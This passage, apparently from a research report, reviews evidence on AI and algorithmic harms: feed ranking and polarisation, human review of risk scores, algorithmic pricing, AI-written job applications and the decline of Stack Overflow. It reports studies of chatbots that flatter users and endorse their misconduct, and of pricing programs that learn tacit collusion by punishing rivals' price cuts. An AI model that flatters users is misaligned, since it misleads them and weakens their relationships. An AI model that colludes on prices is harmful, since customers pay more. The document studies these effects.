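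A feed based on stated preferences might not be better for public life. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, mainly because the new order removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

This was an audit of two lists of tweets, since every user judged both. It measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within hours.

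### Experiments that change the feed

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a much longer test. They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months, and gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change. Two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either, according to Niskanen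 Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues questioned the comparison in the main experiment, because Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking in early November 2020, partway through the study, to limit false claims about the election. They estimated that the changes cut views of untrustworthy news by about a quarter. The ranked feed therefore showed less untrustworthy news than usual for much of the study, which could explain why the chronological feed looked worse on this measure. Because users were assigned to feeds at random, the comparison is still valid for those three months, but it is disputed whether the result also holds for Facebook in ordinary times.

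An experiment on X suggests another reason for the lack of effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 US users for about seven weeks in summer 2023, without the company's help. Some had been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so they could test the effects of switching ranking on as well as off. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the first column. None of the effects in the second column is statistically significant.

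| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

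Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed showed users more posts from political activists, especially conservative ones, and far fewer from news organisations. Some users began to follow the activists, and people who switched ranking off kept following the accounts they had already found. If Facebook works the same way, the 2020 experiment came too late to detect the effect, because Facebook's users had already spent years with a ranked feed.

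This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the study weakens the idea that Meta's emergency measures alone explain the earlier result, since switching ranking off also made no difference on X, at a time when no national election was under way.

A ranking that few users understood moved opinions on a war and a criminal case by amounts that no individual would notice. This affects a collective interest, although a shift to the right is no more harmful in itself than a shift to the left. Switching in either direction had no effect on affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters.

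Other researchers did change affective polarisation by acting directly on hostile posts. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For one week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to other participants' feeds.

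People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. In surveys inside the feed, anger was also about five points lower among people who saw fewer hostile posts and about five points higher among those who saw more. This effect on emotions had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment.

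A chronological feed can still be hostile, which makes the results on polarisation easier to reconcile. Switching to one changes the mix of posts, but users who follow angry people will see their angry posts soon after they are posted. Piccardi and colleagues instead removed nearly all the hostile posts and left the rest.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far. It covered 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election and compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion and moved down insults and outrage. Another added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum. Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their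 own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees.

Stray and colleagues compare this with the slow growth of polarisation in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that the new feeds undid roughly two and a half years of it. The effect looks smaller when expressed as 0.027 SD, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, three of which passed the usual 5% test for significance. If the feeds had changed nothing and the outcomes were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time, but three or more would pass only about 1% of the time, so the new feeds probably changed something.

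With the new feeds, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the feed that added news. The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports another experiment in which alternatives to engagement ranking reduced polarisation and helped people form more accurate beliefs.

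Whether today's feeds harm public life depends partly on what they are compared with, as in the case of the missed brain tumour. In these trials, people who used them liked their opponents slightly less than people who used a feed designed to reduce hostility, but not less than people who used a chronological feed.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Developers commonly train chatbots on users' ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Sycophancy is also a side effect of a proxy target, since an answer that pleases someone doesn't always help them.

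Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. They gave 11 language models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, and the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than humans did. The set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these authors to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the author 51% of the time. (The human rate was zero only because Cheng and colleagues had picked posts with that verdict.)

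The models rarely endorsed users' actions bluntly. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much the flattering version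 changed these ratings, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

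Willingness to repair fell by about 10% in the live chat and by 21% to 28% in the imagined conflicts. The drop was smaller in the live chat probably because people hold firmer views of quarrels they have lived through. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Labelling replies as AI-generated made people trust the flattery less but did not protect them from its effects.

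Participants still preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and, in the live chat, were about 13% more willing to use it again. According to Stanford University, they called the flattering and critical versions objective at the same rate, so they apparently did not notice the flattery.

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved. They didn't include a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. It is therefore unclear whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. The experiments also measured participants' intentions without checking whether they later acted on them.

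Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical chatbot, although blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise.

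Ibrahim and colleagues found a different effect over time. They had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social contact 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and this seemed to account for much of the difference in satisfaction. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. The study was also too short to show how longer use would affect friendships.

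People seem to like flattery, but only up to a point. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, usually because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise reports that users rated an objective assistant lower than an ordinary one, by 0.52 points out of 5 for trust and 0.78 for respect. But they did not rate the ordinary assistant significantly differently from two that the researchers had made more sycophantic.

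In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and what to predict about the stock market. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with either an ordinary AI model or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision.

The ordinary model was biased towards the user, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People who leaned opposite ways still moved 0.22 SD closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected the two sides to move apart. The more sycophantic model brought the sides together less, but did not leave them further apart than no chat at all. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

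Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and objections that come with it. On questions with a correct answer, the chat made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. This is good evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots generally make people's decisions more extreme. It is weaker evidence about quarrels. Even a one-sided chatbot can give a user new facts about the stock market, but when the user describes a fight with a sister, the chatbot has only the user's account to work from.

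### When everyone asks the same assistant

If AI advice brings opposing groups closer together, it may also make people more alike. This can be good when a question has a right answer, but it may be a loss when variety matters, as in fiction or research.

In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and better written, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote without AI.

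In an invented example, a hundred writers each pick a plot at random from 1,000 possibilities. On average they produce about 95 different plots. If an assistant steers them all towards its 20 favourites, they produce at most 20. Each of those plots may be better than the one the writer would have chosen, so each writer has reason to use the assistant, but readers of the whole collection get less variety. In the theory of algorithmic monoculture, employers who share a screening system face a similar conflict between private and common interest.

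The loss may depend on how developers train the assistant. Padmakumar and He had people write essays with two related models, the basic GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays became more alike only with InstructGPT. The similarity came from the text the model contributed, and the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

In 2025 Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mostly by shifting the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. They also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

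This evidence does not prove that a culture loses variety when millions of people use such tools. Writers in an experiment use one assistant in one sitting, whereas an author at work may reject the first ten suggestions or use a model to find out what is too obvious to write. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured does not prove it either, because they compared the average choices of two camps, and those averages can move closer while people within each camp remain as varied as before.

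### The official who has the last word

Agencies often answer concerns about risk scores by promising that staff will make the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says this about its new model, and Dutch officials did check the flagged childcare claims. Human review protects people like Ruth only if reviewers notice the system's errors and are willing to overrule it.

In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction about each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence in the file. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with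 904. These two experiments therefore found no sign of automation bias in one sense of the term, a tendency to defer more to machines than to people.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

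Human reviewers could introduce a disparity even when an AI system treats two groups equally. Suppose the system wrongly flags 1,000 people in each group, and officials overturn 40% of those flags in the majority group but only 20% in the minority. That leaves 600 people wrongly accused in the majority group and 800 in the minority. An auditor who examined only the software would miss this difference.

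In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants did a similar task shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They too gave an algorithm no more weight than an expert, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but civil servants might have behaved this way before the scandal, or might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Distinguishing between these explanations would require results from the same test in an earlier year.

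People who trust software and experts equally may still trust both too much. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms (breast X-rays) with right or wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The wrong suggestions swayed many of them, even though they could see the images themselves. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

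Human reviewers may not notice when an AI system's advice is unfair. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair.

Trials with real decisions are rare. In one in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received defendants' risk scores in only some cases, chosen at random. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the scores did not clearly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. By their analysis, the score alone would have done worse than the judge.

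Even a fairly good reviewer can leave many errors in place when most flags are wrong. Ruth's agency has 1,600 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones. Suppose its officials clear half the wrong flags and a tenth of the correct ones. That leaves 1,440 correct flags and 2,450 wrong ones, which raises precision from 25% to 37%. Most of the people still under suspicion have done nothing wrong. If officials merely confirm what the screen shows, as happened to Ruth, precision does not change.

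Reviewers of flags also cannot help anyone the system failed to flag, such as the Black patients whom the cost model passed over.

An agency that promises human review could test whether it works. It could hide from staff which files the model picked, as the British department does with benefit advances. It could also slip in old files whose correct outcome is known and count how often staff overturn a false flag. An overturn rate near zero would suggest that staff are only signing off on the system's decisions. Without such a count, a claimant who is told that staff make the final decision has little idea how likely they are to correct a mistake.

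### Slow effects and shared ones

An experiment compares people who get a system with people who don't. It can miss a harm that reaches both.

Milli and colleagues warn that experiments comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can miss harm that ranking does to both, because the people whose posts appear in the chronological feed have also learned what ranking rewards. Suppose 30% of the posts in the ranked feed are hostile, compared with 20% in the chronological one. Writers notice that hostility spreads and produce more of it, until the figures are 45% and 35%. An experiment would find a gap of ten percentage points both before and after the change, even though everyone's feed had become much worse.

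The same problem can hide a benefit. Stray and colleagues expect that their feeds would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. That is reasonable but untested, and writers might instead learn to produce posts that a classifier rates as constructive but that are not. The researchers also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

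Short trials also can't show long-term effects. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over three weeks, but nobody knows whether that trend would continue over three years. Longer trials would help, but volunteers drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses.

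Researchers can measure some shared effects by assigning whole groups at random. They might give an assistant to every pupil in some schools and no pupils in others, then compare how varied the essays are. Effects on national politics are harder to measure this way, because users see each other's posts and vote in the same elections. A platform could introduce a new ranking in some countries before others, but outside researchers using a browser extension cannot.

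## Population studies: prices, hiring and shared knowledge

Ruth noticed when her housing benefit stopped, but she and her neighbours would probably not notice if pricing software made their rents 2% higher than they would otherwise have been. A collective harm like this appears only in data on a whole market or community, where many other things are changing at the same time.

To isolate a system's effect, researchers compare places or periods with the system to those without it. Suppose the petrol stations in one town install pricing software, and over the next year their average profit margin rises from 8 to 10 cents a litre. In a similar town without the software, it rises from 8 to 9 cents. This suggests that margins in the first town would have risen by 1 cent anyway, so the software accounts for the other 1 cent. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It works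 only if margins in the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the margins moved together beforehand and whether anything else affected only one town.

### How simulated sellers learn to keep prices high

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing on prices but lets them watch each other's prices and respond. Two firms can therefore keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to answer any price cut with a cut of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at tacit collusion by trial and error.

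The basic simulation has two firms with similar products that cost 1 to make. In ordinary competition both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. A program sets each firm's price, choosing from 15 options between 1.43 and 1.97.

In every round, both programs see the two prices from the round before and set new ones at the same moment. Each program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. An entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

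new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

Here *α* is the speed of learning (0.15 in the main experiment) and *δ* is the weight on future profit (0.95). The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to whichever price has the highest estimate. A run ends once neither program's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times.

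On average, profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded with a cut of about 13%, to 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut won extra sales for one round but reduced that firm's total profit by 3% to 4%, with later rounds discounted. This is the reward-and-punishment pattern that economists look for in collusion. It arises from the last term in the formula. A price cut leads to a round in which even the best option earns little, which lowers the estimate for cutting the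 price. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or gave much less weight to the future, most of the extra profit disappeared.

Learning was very slow. With typical settings, a run took about 850,000 rounds, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but *Artificial Collusion*, a later analysis of the same kind of program, argues that such programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. It also objects that the rivals in these simulations are committed to the same program. A firm could train its software in a simulated market first, but its real competitors might behave differently from the simulated ones. The experiment shows that prices can rise without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show whether this happens in real markets.

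### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, which gives researchers unusually good data and lets pricing software track every competitor. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

No public list showed which stations had bought the pricing software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that they and their co-authors inferred this from four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

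Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station that buys it might be expecting a busy year because of a new road. The study therefore relied on decisions made at brand headquarters, which it measured indirectly by the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. When a brand helps its stations pay for software, they become more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to any one station's prospects.

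| Market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters on average | About 15% higher |
| Stations with no local competitor | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopted | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopted | Almost 40% higher than where none adopted |

An earlier draft by Assad and her co-authors put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. The exact size of each increase is therefore uncertain, but the pattern is the same in both versions.

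Fuel costs are an unlikely explanation, because margins already exclude them and oil prices affect stations with and without the software. Better demand forecasts don't explain the pattern either, since they should also have helped stations with no competitor. Brands may have made other changes when they introduced the software, such as refitting their shops, but a refit should raise a station's margin whether or not its competitor has the software.

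The evidence is less clear on how the software weakened competition. After every station in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishments in the simulation, although a fixed rule to match every cut would produce the same pattern. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that even simple algorithms can raise prices without collusion when they respond automatically to rivals. The stations may also have shared a supplier, since Harrington (2024) notes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. Clark and Ershov could not observe which station used which product, and they urge competition authorities to find out.

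The loss to each driver is small. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase in that margin adds €1.60 to a 50-litre tank. Drivers cannot tell this from an ordinary price change, and would have little basis for a complaint even if they could. Clark and Ershov point out that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result.

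### Rents and shared data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants sued the company and about 50 large landlords, alleging that they had colluded to raise rents. According to the tenants, landlords gave RealPage unpublished details of their leases, and its software used this information to advise competing landlords. The alleged mechanism does not depend on the software learning by trial and error.

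A landlord with ten empty flats normally has a reason to cut rents before the building across the street does, because she doesn't know what tenants there pay or how many flats are empty. If both landlords follow recommendations from software that holds both sets of records, neither has to guess, and empty flats put less pressure on rents. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) describes how this problem arises more generally when firms' algorithms share data or a supplier. The firms make similar predictions, which reduces their uncertainty about each other's prices. This is a form of algorithmic monoculture that harms customers rather than job applicants.

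Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, quotes a RealPage executive who was asked about the software's part in a 14.5% rent rise in Nashville and said, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who sell software have a reason to exaggerate its effect, and rents also rise when a city attracts newcomers or builds too little.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated in 2024 that coordination through pricing software added an average of $25 a month to the rent of some 4.2 million US flats. Later that year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the extra cost at $70 a month. Both estimates depend on a model of how readily tenants would move elsewhere, because nobody can observe what the same flats would have cost without the software. But Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords who used the software cut rents faster in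 a slump and filled more of their flats.

The tenants' case ended without a verdict. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settlements cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software. The companies that settled denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their practices. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right that tenants were paying an extra $105 million a month, the fund of nearly $360 million would cover less than four months of the seven-year period.

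Governments have also sued. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The US Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, from November 2025, would stop the software from using competitors' unpublished data to set current rents and would let it train on such data only when they are at least a year old.

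If landlords joined the scheme to keep rents up together, as the tenants alleged, they intended the harm and it belongs with misuse. A landlord who bought the software to fill empty flats faster, without thinking about where its data came from, did not intend that harm. The case never reached a verdict, so no court has decided how many landlords were of each kind.

Pricing software also has advantages. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that it helps firms adjust quickly to market changes, so that goods go to the people who value them most and suppliers learn where to invest. A supermarket that lowers the price of yoghurt as its sell-by date approaches also throws less away, and it can do this with its own sales records. Where the harm comes from pooling unpublished data, a ban on pooling would leave most of these benefits in place.

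### When every application letter is good

The audits of hiring software tested whether it treats some applicants worse than others. AI can also harm applicants even when employers read every letter themselves and judge it fairly.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job that 20 of them could do well. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes effort, and 16 of the 20 able applicants write one, compared with 16 of the other 80. An employer who picks at random from the tailored letters has a 50% chance of hiring someone able. Once a chatbot can write a tailored letter in seconds, all 100 applicants send one, and the chance falls to 20%. The likelihood ratio, which is the share of able applicants who send a tailored letter divided by the share of the others who do, falls from 4 (80% divided by 20%) to 1, so the employer can no longer use the letter to distinguish able applicants from the rest.

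Economists call a tailored application letter a signal. It carries information because it takes effort, and able people find that effort easier or more worthwhile. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for short jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250 each and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the writer had read the advertisement and understood the task.

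The letters' average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 7.5 in the last few months of the data. Letters written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Employers also gave the letters less weight. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, but by 2024 it helped only as much as bidding about $15 less.

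The employers had good reason to change. Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and those who wrote such letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, a better letter no longer predicted better work. Among letters written with the website's AI tool, those that took longest scored lower.

Weak demand for programmers does not seem to explain this, although technology companies were laying off staff at the time. Employers in the sample posted about 1,440 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 1,380 afterwards, and the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by only 3%. A slump would also make work harder to find for everyone without breaking the link between good letters and good work. Crowding is a more serious rival explanation, because applications per job rose from 29 to 63 and an employer with 63 letters may skim them.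 The timing suggests that AI was the main cause, since the value of a good letter began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further when the website introduced its own tool in April 2023. AI may also have caused some of the crowding by making it easier to apply.

Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate who lost work, which these comparisons do not show. In the model, workers differ in ability and in the lowest pay they would accept. Each worker chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the letter, and employers infer ability from the letter. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information.

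In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The largest drop in hiring, 24%, was among able workers who needed higher pay. Employers had been able to tell from their letters that they were worth the money, and without that evidence the cheaper bid tended to win. Country, experience and reputation were poor substitutes, explaining only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they got less able workers but paid them less. The total benefit to workers and employers together fell by only 1%, so the main effect was on who got the work.

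The 19% loss comes from a simulation, and the real loss is probably smaller. Employers still valued a good letter at $15 in 2024, whereas the simulation treated letters as worthless. The simulation also left out everything else AI does for programmers, including help with the work itself. Galdin and Silbert inferred workers' ability from their bids and the time they spent on applications, rather than testing it. The result may not apply to employers who interview candidates and check references.

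Some people gain when writing becomes easier, such as a good programmer who writes poor English. In an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, job seekers who had software help writing their résumés were more likely to find work. Such help can make one applicant stand out, but it cannot do so for every applicant at once.

### Where programmers used to ask questions

A different problem is that people stop contributing to public knowledge sites. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. The answers stay online, so someone with the same question five years later can find them with a search.

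*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), by Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%. The final version, published in 2024, put the reduction at 25% within six months. The study compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release than before, but it had no comparison group, so this figure includes any decline that was already under way.

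The early estimates now look small. By the end of 2025, Stack Overflow was receiving only a few thousand new questions a month, compared with roughly 100,000 shortly before ChatGPT. A study of ChatGPT's first six months can't establish that AI caused that whole drop. That study's comparison would also no longer work, because language models are now very good at mathematics and China has strong models of its own.

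*Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Burtch and colleagues that found fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. If programmers were asking fewer questions because they had less work, they should also have asked fewer on Reddit.

Stack Overflow's rules and culture are harder to rule out. Its users often met with hostility, and *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) suggests that this may have helped drive them to ChatGPT, whose answers were friendlier. The site also banned AI-generated posts on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, so timing alone cannot separate the ban's effect from the chatbot's. The ban could account for some missing answers, but it gave people no reason to stop asking genuine questions.

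*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from 33% to 7% of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The share of basic questions fell most on popular topics, for which language models had the most training data. Among other programming languages, the changes were also larger in the more widely used ones. It is not obvious why unfriendly moderators, who might also drive away beginners, would do so mainly on the topics that chatbots know best. A check on 2019 to 2022 found no similar shift between popular and rare topics.

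Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes, but their figures are shares of a shrinking number of questions. If advanced questions rise from 15% to 54% of the total, their number still falls when the total drops by more than about 72%. Stack Overflow's total fell by well over 90%, so programmers are almost certainly posting far fewer advanced questions than before, too.

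In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported a smaller loss. It said that human visits had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024, and blamed chatbots and search engines that answer questions directly, as well as young people's preference for social video. This is much weaker evidence than the Stack Overflow studies because it has no comparison group. The Foundation had also just revised its method for telling humans from bots, after finding that bots posing as people had inflated its earlier counts. Wikipedia depends on some of its readers becoming editors or donors, but the fall in visits does not show that the number or quality of its articles has fallen.

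The people who left Stack Overflow for chatbots mostly gained by it, because a chatbot answers within seconds, adapts the answer to the user's own code and accepts repeated questions. But other people lose, because they can't read a solution that a programmer finds in a private chat. Thousands of strangers could read one posted on Stack Overflow, and so could the developers of language models. Meta trained its first LLaMA models partly on posts from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. The loss is a data externality in reverse, since it arises when people stop disclosing information.

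The damage would be delayed. A model can answer questions about old software because people discussed it in public for years. If everyone asks a chatbot about a new programming tool, the next model will have few public discussions to learn from. For a while, people still asked about new tools on Stack Overflow. The share of questions there about OpenAI's programming interface, on which early models had little data, rose almost nineteenfold after ChatGPT's release.

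It is uncertain how much future models will need such discussions. They can read a tool's documentation and source code and run a program to see whether it works. AI companies also have records of their users' conversations, which show what people ask and sometimes whether the answer helped. Some of the knowledge that volunteers used to publish may therefore survive in those records, where a company can train on it but a student, a rival developer or a volunteer with a better answer cannot see it.

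## Incident databases and surveys: how common the harms are

Each study described so far covers one system, one market or one group of volunteers. To estimate how common harm from AI systems is overall, researchers count reported incidents or ask people whether AI has harmed them. The figures from both methods are easy to misread.

### How three databases collect cases

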